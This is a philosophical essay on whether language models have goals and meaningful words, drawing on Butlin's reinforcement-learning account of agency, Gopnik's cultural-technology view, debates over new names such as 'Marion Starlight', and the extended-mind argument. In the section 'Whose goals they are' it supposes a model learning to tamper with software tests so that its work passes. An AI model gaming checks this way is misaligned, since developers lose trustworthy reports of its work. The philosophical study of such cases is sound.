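Training might still produce only the function of predicting text. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod reports in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) that Butlin doubted in 2021, for this reason, that a language model's output could be meaningful. Predicting text seems to concern how words relate to each other rather than to the world. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the first stage of training favours the most likely next word even if it is false or unsuitable.

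Goldstein and Levinstein reply that keeping track of the world can be a means of predicting text. A model will continue a physics textbook more accurately if it has some grasp of physics, so training on prediction can select for that grasp. Similarly, natural selection favours every trait ultimately because it helps organisms leave descendants, but eyes are still for seeing and hearts are still for pumping blood.

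Similarly, part of a network could have the function of tracking an Othello board, even though the whole network is for predicting moves. When researchers directly altered Othello-GPT's internal record of the board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The record therefore affects the model's predictions, as it would have to if training had selected it for that effect.

The later stages of training add other functions. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that when people rate a model's replies, training selects against unsuitable replies because they are unsuitable, however probable the words may be. Grindrod describes a similar argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who think that this stage can give a model the function of matching its output to the world. Fodor's objection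 applies to this function too. Raters reward answers that they judge to be true, so if they keep missing the same errors, the history of training fits "produce answers that look true" better than "produce true answers".

None of these functions is a goal. A record of a board can have a function, as an eye does, without pursuing anything. Grindrod uses Millikan's theory to explain how a model's words can be true or false. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that even if this proposal is right, it doesn't justify attributing mental properties to the model.

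### How training could produce goals

Butlin argues that some kinds of training give a system goals, while others give it only functions. In supervised learning, the system learns from correct answers, much as a base model does. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. It meets Dretske's conditions, because it learned to answer "panda" when its internal states correlated with pictures of pandas. But its answer to one picture did not affect which picture came next, so it could not learn to do one thing for the sake of another. Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak and that AlexNet has no goals.

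In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct output. The system acts, receives a number as a reward, and faces a new situation that depends partly on what it did. One example is DQN, which reached human-level performance on Atari video games in 2015. Its inputs were the picture on the screen and the game score. For each situation s and action a, it estimated the total reward that would follow, written Q(s, a), and it corrected the estimate after each action by means of an error:

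error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Imagine a game in which the player can either take a coin, which scores 1 point, or pick up a key, which scores nothing but lets the player open a door worth 10 points. Taking the coin or opening the door ends the game. Suppose all the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it opens the door, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and its estimate for the key rises to 2.25. This is already more than the coin is worth, so the system comes to prefer the key for what it leads to, although picking it up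 has never scored a point.

Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour. On his account, a system is an agent if and only if it has learned to produce outputs through a process sensitive to their usefulness in this way. A program that plans a route through a maze from a map its programmer supplied is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent either, because its choices never change the situation it faces next.

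A base model isn't an agent by this standard either. Its output affects its later input when people use it, but not during training, so it could not learn to exploit this effect.

Training on people's ratings is harder to classify. If a whole reply counts as one output, the model is like the slot-machine player, because each reply gets one rating and the next request is unrelated. If each token counts as an output, each one changes the situation for the next, and the model can learn to begin a reply in a way that makes a good ending more likely. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, in which a model issues commands, sees the results and receives a reward if the task succeeds. That seems to meet Butlin's standard however one counts the outputs. This holds even after the weights stop changing, because the earlier learning still explains what the system does.

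Under this standard, a system could behave exactly like an agent without being one, which many people will find strange. Butlin holds that if engineers used supervised learning to make a network copy every move of a reinforcement-learning system, the copy would not be an agent, because its own training would not have been sensitive to the results of those moves. Developers often train one language model to imitate another, so an agent and a non-agent might perform the same tasks equally well.

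Theories based on selection face a more extreme version of this problem. On these theories, the states of a creature with no history of selection would have no functions and therefore no meaning, which *Making AI Intelligible* calls arguably a bad result. Butlin accepts a similar conclusion, that an exact replica of a person that came into being by chance would not be an agent at first. Anyone who finds this incredible has a reason to look for agency in what a system can do now rather than in how it came to be.

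### Whose goals they are

Even if reinforcement learning gives a system goals, engineers chose the reward. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but whose objectives remain grounded in human design and use. Goldstein and Levinstein raise a similar doubt about language agents, which take their objectives from a user's instructions. In the museum example, training may have given the model a general tendency to complete tasks, but the goal of buying Saturday tickets came from the person who asked.

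Dennett's robot suggests that the source of a goal does not settle whose goal it is. The builder gave the robot its mission, but the robot could still end up working against the builder. A trained model could do something similar. Suppose developers want a model to write working software, and reward it whenever its software passes a set of tests. The model could learn to tamper with the tests. It would then be failing to do what its developers intended, like the guide dog that heads for the sandwich. Unlike a broken thermostat, though, it would be taking effective steps towards a result its developers did not want.

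This would be some evidence that the model had a goal that was not simply its developers'. But the model would still differ from the dog, which has to eat to stay alive, and some philosophers think only something that must keep itself going can have goals of its own.

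## The view that language models are libraries

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for goals in a language model, just as it would be in a library. The best known is Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley. She groups language models with writing, print, libraries and Wikipedia as "cultural technologies". In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes from her essay *Stone Soup AI*, she says that cultural technologies give people access to information that other people have created.

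### Language models as cultural technologies

Gopnik set out the view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare language models with markets and bureaucracies as well as libraries. The price of copper compresses many facts about mines, factories and buyers into one figure that people can use without knowing those facts. The summary is lossy, meaning that nobody can recover the details from it. A language model summarises a huge body of writing in a similar way. It also lets people rework what it summarises, for instance by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated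 the model's replies during training.

Farrell and colleagues think language models are no more agents than library card catalogues were. They argue that people and other animals perceive a changing world, build models of it, revise them as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals, while a language model only samples text and has no conception of truth or falsity. They add that people are quick to see agents where there are none, and talk about markets and states as if these had wishes. They accept, however, that engineers might one day build an artificial agent.

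Gopnik's version centers on a contrast between language models and children. As Farrell explains in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025), children find out what causes what by experimenting, and culture passes on what people have found. A language model works on the written record of those experiments, so Gopnik expects it to be better at passing on knowledge than at making discoveries.

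Shalizi (2025) argues in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and don't even have goals in the way a thermostat does. He describes them as probability models fitted to text, and says a prompt only determines which texts are probable next. On his account, if a user tells a model to be an agent, it produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent, but this doesn't make the model an agent.

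This description suits a base model best. Shalizi himself notes that training on people's ratings is meant to produce a different distribution from the original text's. On Butlin's account, reinforcement learning on long tasks would seem to give a model goals.

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) defend the opposite view, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They accuse many sceptics of what amounts to the redescription fallacy, treating a system that predicts text as *just* a text predictor. They also deny that a model's mistakes show that it has no mind, since children make things up too. These replies refute two poor arguments for the library view, but the comparison with markets and catalogues doesn't depend on either argument.

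Both camps have largely kept their positions in 2026. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, agrees that a random draw among possible next words is not a choice. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) takes a middle position. It holds that models produce cultural patterns that arise from how companies train them, and that these patterns make the models more than neutral instruments but are not evidence of a mind.

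Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, returns to the folktale of stone soup, in which travellers claim to make soup from stones while villagers supply all the real ingredients. The John Templeton Foundation describes a talk in Los Angeles where she told the same story. When someone asked what would change her mind, she said it would be a system that explored the outside world by itself and changed what it thought as a result. A language agent partly meets this standard. It can run a program, read the error message and try something else, but it stores what it finds out in its context window or memory files, not in its weights.

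The library view also combines the claim that language models are cultural technologies with the claim that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The first claim could be true without the second. A librarian passes on other people's knowledge, as a library does, but also has beliefs and desires. A language model could likewise be a cultural technology and have such attitudes, unless something else rules them out. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call the view that accepts both claims "bibliotechnism" and ask whether it can explain how models produce meaningful text.

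### How new text could inherit its meaning

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the name refers to the poet because the biographer uses it to refer to him. Lederman and Mahowald call this basic meaning, a term they reserve for words that come directly from an agent. The name in a printed copy of the biography also refers to the poet, but only because a chain of copying leads back to the biographer. They call this derivative meaning. If bibliotechnism is right, any meaning in a language model's output must be derivative.

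Language models write sentences that no author wrote, which is a difficulty for this view because those sentences don't seem to be copies of anything. Lederman and Mahowald approach the problem by starting with a photocopier and moving step by step to more complicated machines.

A photocopier can produce meaningful pages even if nobody means it to. Suppose a page of the biography flies into a faulty copier, which starts up by accident. "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because the new words have a suitable causal connection to the old ones.

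The next machine is an n-gram model, a simple kind of language model. It samples each word from the words that followed the previous n − 1 words in its collection of text. If n is 1,000, the previous 999 words will almost never occur in more than one place, so the model copies out a passage. Its sentences have derivative meaning for the same reason the photocopier's do.

If n is 1, the model ignores the previous words and draws every word at random from the collection. Each word is still a copy, so "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet. Suppose "Shakespeare" is one word in 100,000 of the collection, "was" one in 100, "born" one in 10,000, "in" one in 50 and "1564" one in a million. The model then has about one chance in 5 × 10^18 of producing the biographer's sentence in five draws. Lederman and Mahowald judge that if it did, each word would have a meaning but the sentence would have none,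 like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of writing. Random drawing does not pass on the "glue" that held the original sentence together.

A model that looks back one word does slightly better. It may produce "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". But nothing directly connects "plays" with "Shakespeare", and Lederman and Mahowald think the longer sentences such a model produces are probably meaningless too.

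A program can also keep the glue without copying whole sentences. It could find the names in a sentence and swap them for names picked at random from its collection. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and which perhaps nobody had written before. The result is reliably a sentence because the program takes the name from one place and the structure from another, and preserves both. The new sentence therefore has derivative meaning.

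A language model could work in a similar way on a larger scale, provided it preserves the right feature of its training text. Lederman and Mahowald propose that this feature is intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible in English if and only if somebody could understand an instance of it in line with the language's conventions. Preserving grammar is not enough, because a grammatical sentence can be nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is false but intelligible, so a model that gets facts wrong can still preserve intelligibility.

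Their condition for derivative meaning is that a model be causally sensitive to the intelligibility of its training text, in such a way that it passes this feature on. They offer a rough test:

1. If the training text were intelligible, would the output reliably be intelligible?
2. If the training text were unintelligible, would the output reliably be unintelligible?

Language models seem to pass this test. Nearly all their output is intelligible, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald don't treat the test as a definition, since they think a machine could pass it without being causally sensitive, or fail it despite being causally sensitive.

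On this account it doesn't matter that language models handle fragments of words, just as it doesn't matter that a photocopier responds only to ink. A program that draws single letters at random produces nonsense, but one that bases each letter on the previous nine might produce real words quite reliably. Lederman and Mahowald would take that as evidence that the program was passing on words, although it works only with letters.

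### Names that nobody has used before

New sentences made of old words are therefore not a serious problem for the library view, but new names are harder for it to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century and wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy. Starlight took part in the Committee of Public Safety, which oversaw the Reign of Terror, grew increasingly paranoid, and was executed when the Terror ended.

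The name "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Robespierre. But the task succeeds only if nobody in the training text had called him that, and then no chain of copying leads from the name back to him.

In their second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. It might draw a boat, call the sail "Orrin", and write that Orrin leans to the left. Here the part is new as well as its name, so nobody can have referred to it before. Lederman and Mahowald don't include such a picture, but they cite earlier experiments in which models drew pictures with code and then identified and altered parts of them.

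They regard the picture as the more powerful example, and it has the further advantage that anyone can see which part is the sail. GPT-4's description also comes close to fitting Louis de Saint-Just, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. A person playing this game could say which of the two they had in mind, but it is less clear that there is a fact about which one GPT-4 had in mind.

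### Whose intentions could supply the reference

If the new names refer, and language models have no attitudes, the reference must come from some person's attitudes. The people who wrote the training text can't have supplied it. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether it came from the people who rated the model's replies, the model's makers, the user who wrote the prompt or the reader of the result.

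Coelho Mollo and Millière give the raters a central role. But text from base models, which have had no feedback from raters, also seems meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that a base model could do the naming task well enough that there would be equal reason to think its names refer.

The case that a language model's words get their meaning from its makers' intentions rests on a comparison with instruments. A very precise thermometer may show a temperature that nobody has thought about. The reading still stands for that temperature because the maker intended all its readings to work this way. The makers of a language model might have an equally general intention about its words, and *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a view of this kind. Lederman and Mahowald reply by imagining two teams that build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure the probability of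 sentences for another program. They find it odd to suppose that only the chatbot's output would be meaningful.

In Dennett's story, the internal state of a drinks machine's coin detector takes on a new meaning when the machine is put to use in Panama. Anyone who accepts this may not find it odd that two copies of a language model could differ because of how they are used.

The user might also supply the reference, by intending that whatever name the model produces should stand for the person who best fits the description. Lederman and Mahowald object by imagining a machine that feeds a model random strings of words, one of which happens to be the request for a made-up name. They think that if the model gave the same answer, "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, although no user had intended anything. A defender of bibliotechnism could reject this judgement because, by Lederman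 and Mahowald's own account, the random request would have no meaning as a sentence, so it isn't obvious that the response would introduce a name.

Lederman and Mahowald consider an appeal to readers the most promising option for anyone who thinks that the new names refer but that models have no attitudes. Cappelen and Dever developed a theory of this kind in *Making AI Intelligible*. Any such theory has to deal with accidental writing. Suppose a Shakespeare enthusiast writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" on a beach, and further along the wind blows the sand into the same shape. Readers would understand both the same way, but intuitively only the enthusiast's sentence means anything.

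Cappelen and Dever can exclude marks made by the wind, because their theory favours the interpretation that gives the reader the most knowledge, and nobody gains knowledge from random marks. But a frog might evolve to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds to English speakers like "rain". A listener could learn about the next day's weather from the croak. The theory then seems to count it as a word, although the frog isn't speaking English.

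One possible repair is to require a suitable history as well as a reader. The words "pamphlet" and "monarchy" in GPT-4's text descend from words that people have used, whereas the frog's croak and the marks in the sand have no connection with English. GPT-4's text would then contain a meaningful description, and a reader could take the new name to stand for whoever fits it. This excludes the frog and the wind, but it doesn't explain how the name could refer to anyone before someone read the text.

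### The argument that the output means nothing

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) argues that the words a language model produces lack even derivative meaning, whether they are old words or new names. On their view, words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and language models have no such intentions.

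Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example in which Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and her listeners think she is talking about that. The sentence is true as her listeners interpret it, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that it is false, because Sita meant the animal. If so, her intention settles the meaning even though every listener understands her differently, which also counts against the view that readers determine meaning.

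The intention needn't be deliberate. Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal, connect it with the word, and say "bat" because of this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing equivalent. The software that divides text into tokens groups characters by how often they occur together, not by what they mean, and it gives "bat" the same number in a story about caves as in a story about cricket. Training then teaches the model to predict tokens. Since a similar network could train on brain scans or proteins, Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that anything in a language model registers that its tokens are language.

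The point about "bat" holds only at the start of the calculation. Later stages take account of the surrounding tokens, so "bat" near "cave" and "bat" near "cricket" lead to different internal states. Othello-GPT, trained only on moves, also kept a record of the board. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea adds that a similar argument would apply to brains, since a description of neurons firing doesn't mention intentions, but people have them. These replies show that a description of the parts can't rule out intentions in language models, though they don't show that the models have any.

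Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain how people learn so much from meaningless text. They adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling through sand leaves a trail that happens to look like a sentence. A passer-by can read the trail as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning". Readers do the same with a chatbot. If someone asks which mammals can fly and the reply mentions a bat, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant, and learns something true. But the comparison leaves out the important fact that a chatbot regularly gives relevant answers because of what people wrote in its training text, whereas the ant's trail looks like a sentence by accident.

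Lederman and Mahowald base their theory on that difference, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond to it directly. They agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, since the copier preserves what Carson wrote. To show that a language model preserves no meaning, they imagine a community that writes the same strings of words as English speakers but means very different things by them. A model trained on this community's writing would have the same weights and produce the same output as one trained on English speakers' writing. They conclude that language models are sensitive to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility.

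But a photocopier would also make the same marks in both communities, and its copies would mean one thing in ours and another in theirs. The imagined community could understand the model's output, just as it understands its own writing, so the model would still pass Lederman and Mahowald's test. The example shows at most that a model doesn't detect what words mean, which a machine doesn't need to do to pass on their meaning.

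Hattiangadi and Schoubye also question whether a language model's output is intelligible. If understanding a text only requires finding some language in which it makes sense, almost any text is intelligible, and it has only ersatz meaning. But if it requires grasping what the producer meant, the model's output is unintelligible, because nobody meant anything by it. A bibliotechnist could reply that the model's words count as English because they descend from the English words in its training text, whatever other languages they might fit.

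Other philosophers think a history of this kind is enough for a name to refer. In *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025), Steffen Koch argues that chains of communication connect the names in a model's output to the people and things that earlier writers meant. In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag responds to a similar argument by claiming that a word's history does not generally determine what it refers to. Saul Kripke, who made the idea of such chains famous, held that each new user must also intend to follow the earlier use. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. This dispute concerns names that already have a history, which "Marion Starlight" does not.

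### What follows from the new names

Kripke's theory also requires a person who introduces a name to intend to use it for a particular thing. If every new name requires such an intention, then either GPT-4 intended to refer to someone or "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are confident that language models have no intentions, so they must deny that the name refers. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the name appears to refer, and that this should make us somewhat more confident that language models have attitudes. Their conclusion appeals especially to interpretationists, who judge from a system's behaviour whether it has attitudes.

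The increase in confidence should be small, because words can seem meaningful without being so, as the writing in the sand does. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a simple solution, which is to accept that most of a model's text has derivative meaning but deny that the new names refer. This causes little trouble for Marion Starlight, because the rest of the description uses old words and a reader could still work out that it fits Robespierre. It causes more trouble for the picture. If the model writes that Orrin leans to the left, and the sail does lean to the left, it is awkward to insist that the sentence isn't true.

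Defenders of the library view therefore have no settled account of how a system without intentions could introduce a name. Attributing attitudes to the system would fill this gap, but so would a theory of naming that doesn't require them, and some ordinary cases suggest that such a theory is possible. A language agent might save its notes in a file called "saturday-plan" and open them by that name the next day. The name picks out the file because programmers designed the computer's filing system to connect the two, much as the thermometer's maker connected readings with temperatures. We can explain why the right file opens without deciding what the model intended. No comparable mechanism connects "Marion Starlight" with Robespierre, so a defender of the library view still has to explain how the name refers to him or deny that it refers.

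## When a notebook becomes part of someone's mind

A library has no goals, but a store of text might still be part of the mind of someone who has goals. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. If they are right, the same could be true of a chatbot that a person consults all day, and perhaps of a language agent's memory file. This leaves open whether becoming part of a mind could ever make something an agent.

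### The parity principle

The argument begins with Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players can turn a shape in their imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. The researchers David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to move it into position.

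Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's work is part of the player's thinking, it is hard to see why the button's work isn't, since the computation is the same and only its location differs. Their conclusion, called the parity principle, is that something outside the head is part of a person's cognitive process if it does a job we would readily call cognitive inside the head.

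In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark calls the principle a rule of thumb for judging whether a process is cognitive without regard to where it takes place. The process doesn't have to work as a human brain does. Clark imagines a Martian born with the implant's machinery in its head, and thinks nobody would hesitate to say that the Martian turns shapes in its mind.

### Otto and Inga

Tetris concerns a process. The philosopher Brie Gertler singles out a second and more contentious part of the argument, which concerns particular beliefs. Clark and Chalmers compare Otto with Inga, whose memory is normal. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto hears about it too, and gets there with the help of his notebook. Their argument has five steps:

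1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called the address to mind.
2. Stored information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding what a person thinks and does.
3. The entry in the notebook plays the same role for Otto as Inga's memory plays for her.
4. Being outside the head does not by itself prevent something from playing that role.
5. Otto therefore also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and his notebook holds part of that belief.

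One can reject the first step by saying that only conscious beliefs are real. On this view, Otto has no belief about the address until he reads it. Inga also has none until she remembers it, and people in dreamless sleep believe nothing. Clark finds this position consistent but unattractive.

Most objections are to the third step. The most common is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and acquires a belief about the museum when he reads the entry. Clark and Chalmers reply that we could also describe Inga as believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. Nobody does, because the extra step explains nothing. Clark and Chalmers think it explains nothing in Otto's case either, because he uses his notebook so habitually.

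The notebook is also easier to lose than a memory, and Otto can't read it in the dark. But Inga's memory can fail when she is drunk, and we don't say that her beliefs vanish when she falls asleep. Unlike Inga, Otto has to use his eyes to retrieve information. Clark and Chalmers compare this to the robot in the film *The Terminator*, whose memories appear as a display in its field of vision. They doubt that this would stop the memories from being beliefs.

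Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin of Otto who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The two men are physically identical from the skin inwards, yet one will walk to 53rd Street and the other to 51st. Clark and Chalmers say the men have different beliefs, because this explains why they walk to different streets. A critic can reply that the men's brains will differ as soon as each has read his entry, and that this difference explains their walks equally well.

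Not everything that a person looks up counts. If Otto used a guidebook once, Clark and Chalmers would be much less willing to say that he already believed what was in it. They list four features that make the notebook a clear case:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he finds automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

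They are unsure about the last of these, since people may acquire ordinary beliefs without noticing, for instance through subliminal perception.

### Connected to a mind, or part of one

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and mockingly answer for Clark that it was coupled to the mathematician. Two things are coupled if they are connected and affect each other. Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of inferring from coupling that one thing is part of the other, a mistake they call the coupling-constitution fallacy.

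Aizawa's blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010) repeats two earlier examples. A metal strip in a thermostat expands as a room warms, and this controls the heating, but only the strip expands. The heart pumps blood to the kidneys, but only the kidneys filter it.

These examples show that a connection is not enough. But the argument about Otto depends on the notebook entry's role as well as its connection with him. Adams and Aizawa say that Clark would have to treat a rock as part of someone's memory if the person always carried and trusted it. But a plain rock contains no address, so it can't guide anyone to a museum.

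Clark also finds it almost unintelligible to ask whether a pencil is itself cognitive, because he thinks the question makes no more sense when asked about a single neuron. Aizawa responds that calling the left half of the brain cognitive seems perfectly intelligible. Adams and Aizawa think resolving the dispute requires a theory of what makes any process cognitive, and they admit that psychology has no established one.

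They propose that a cognitive process must involve original intentionality, meaning content that is not derived. The words in Otto's notebook have only derived content, because their meaning depends on the conventions of English. Clark replies that people sometimes reason by picturing the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram, and the meaning of the overlap also depends on convention.

Adams and Aizawa answer that convention settles what circles on paper mean, but a mental picture of them may get its content in some other way. A community can agree that a yellow flag means surrender, but not on what the firing of certain neurons means, because nobody can pick out the right neurons. They grant that nobody could have pictured the circles this way before the convention existed. But nobody could have pictured a car before cars existed either, and we don't conclude that the content of a mental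 picture of a car is conventional.

Clark gives a better example of another kind of Martian, whose brain stores images of printed words and reads them later. We would surely count this as memory, although the stored words have derived content. If so, a store can hold derived content and still belong to a mind, as long as it is suitably linked to states whose content is not derived. Otto's notebook has such a link whenever he reads and understands it.

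Adams and Aizawa require only that a cognitive process involve some non-derived content, and they say it is unclear how much. Otto's whole process of deciding to go, looking up the address and setting off involves plenty of such content. Their condition therefore excludes the notebook only if what happens in it counts as a separate process, which is the point in dispute.

### Remembering and looking up

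Human memory has peculiarities that notebooks lack. For example, people who hear a list of words remember the first and last ones best, but the middle of a written list is as easy to read as the ends. Adams and Aizawa doubt that any interesting scientific laws would cover memories, notebooks, photograph albums and tattoos together.

*Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) develops this objection. The philosopher Mark Rowlands had argued that working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using, must lie largely outside the head, since people can keep only about seven items in short-term memory. Rupert replies that people following a long conversation keep track of who said what in their heads. Someone who tried to do it on paper would be constantly writing and turning pages, and the conversation would break down. A theory of conversation has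 to explain this difference, so Rupert thinks it should treat memory and notes as different kinds of thing.

Rupert prefers the view that thinking relies heavily on outside things but doesn't include them. He points out that historians can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. If psychologists can explain Otto's behaviour by saying he uses a notebook, Rupert sees no reason to adopt the more radical view that the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

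Clark accepts that notebooks and memory store information differently. Memories merge and shift, while a notebook entry doesn't change while the book is closed. Misleading questions about a road accident can change what a witness remembers about the colour of a car, but not what the witness wrote down at the time. Clark replies that both records guide what a person says and does, and that this is enough for a belief. He also suspects that processes inside the brain differ from one another as much as they differ from processes outside it.

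The two sides are partly explaining different things. We can explain why Otto turned into 53rd Street by saying that he had the address and relied on it, but a psychologist predicting which appointments he will miss needs to know whether he keeps them in his head or on paper. Rupert's evidence counts strongly against a single science of memory that covers both kinds of storage, but less strongly against the everyday explanation of Otto's walk.

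### How far the mind would spread

If a notebook can hold beliefs, other stores might too, and a person with a telephone might have millions of beliefs. Rupert imagines that Otto can always call directory enquiries, gets through easily, and accepts any number the operator gives him. Otto then appears to meet the first three conditions for every listed number, but it is absurd to say he already knows them all.

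The fourth condition solves the problem, because Otto has never consciously accepted most of those numbers. But Rupert argues that conscious acceptance happens in the head, so this solution would give the head a special status again, and it would be more natural to say that the mind uses the notebook than that the mind includes it. Clark had elsewhere suggested that an outside store must be tailored to the person. Rupert asks whether Otto would know all the numbers if he were a king who had ordered his subjects to compile a telephone directory for him.

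Clark and Chalmers expect the internet to fail several of the conditions for most people, though it might meet them for someone who relies on it and trusts it to an unusual degree. Clark's later list has only the first three conditions, and he thinks looking things up on Google with a phone fails because people don't automatically accept what they find. This reasoning works well for search results that people weigh before believing, but less well for telephone numbers, which hardly anyone questions.

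A defender of the extended mind can concede to Rupert that Otto's consciousness has a special part in deciding what belongs to his mind, and still hold that some of what belongs to it is on paper. The view would be less revolutionary than it first sounds, but Otto's notebook would still count as part of his mind and the telephone directory would not.

### Parity needs an agent to start from

Even if every objection to Otto's notebook fails, the argument would not show that a notebook can be an agent. It seems to assume that there is already an agent for the notebook to join:

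1. The four conditions test whether a store belongs to a particular person's mind.
2. To apply them, we need to know what that person does, trusts and has accepted, and which information is relevant to the person's aims.
3. A store can therefore pass only if somebody with aims already exists.
4. Passing can show that an agent's mind includes more than we thought, but it can't show that there is an agent where there was none before.

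Clark likewise denies that the notebook would be a cognitive system on its own. He claims only that it has a cognitive role as part of everything Otto does with information. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's remark that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". Adams and Aizawa turn the same point into a criticism, saying that if a process is cognitive because it is connected to a cognitive agent, somebody still has to explain what makes anything a cognitive agent.

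Otto and his notebook are unequal partners because only Otto has desires. The notebook supplies the address of the exhibition, which it would still contain without him. If he lost the notebook, he would still want to see the exhibition, though he might not find it.

This argument requires only that the whole system of Otto and his notebook has aims, and that we can tell this from something other than the four conditions. It is compatible with Clark and Chalmers's view that Otto himself is an extended system, made up of a body and a notebook. It doesn't assume a small inner Otto who owns the notebook and makes the decisions. The philosopher Keith Butler objected to the extended mind on the ground that control always lies in the brain. Clark replies that if only the part in final control counted as the mind, most of the brain would be excluded too, since the parts that store long-term memories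 don't make decisions.

Every agent is made of parts that have no aims of their own, such as neurons, so things that aren't agents can combine to form one. But our evidence that Otto's neurons form an agent is how he lives and acts, not that each neuron is a reliable resource for the others. A language agent's model and memory file might also form an agent together. The file's resemblance to Otto's notebook wouldn't show that they do, because Otto had goals before he bought the notebook, and we are trying to find out whether the model has any.

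The argument is less clear when the store holds a person's aims. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a regular waiter who remembers somebody's favourite meals might hold part of that person's desires. Suppose Otto also forgets his plans, and acts on one only when he reads "See the exhibition on Saturday". The plan still seems to be his, because he made it and still cares about art. If he cared about nothing except what he found written down, it would be much harder to say what he contributed as an agent. A language agent that takes its task from a file may be more like this Otto than the one who still cares about art.

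### Couples and crews

Clark and Chalmers think two people who depend unusually closely on each other could hold some of each other's beliefs. Suppose Ruth always remembers the family's appointments and Daniel always remembers people's names, and each trusts the other completely. Ruth's memory of Friday's dentist appointment could then be part of Daniel's mind as well as her own.

This doesn't create a third agent. Ruth and Daniel each had aims before they met and would keep them if they separated. It also doesn't follow that their minds have merged, since they share only particular memories. If they decide to buy a house together, the couple might arguably have an aim, but that would be because of their joint plan, which they could make even if each remembered both names and appointments well.

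Ruth is still an agent even though part of her memory serves as Daniel's notebook. So finding that a chatbot is part of its user's mind would not show that the chatbot lacks goals.

Groups present a bigger challenge. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how a team navigates a large ship. Some members take the bearings of landmarks, another records them, and another draws lines on a chart to find the ship's position. According to Rupert, Hutchins thinks that such a group can remember, perceive and test hypotheses, and that it can be in a mental state that none of its members is in.

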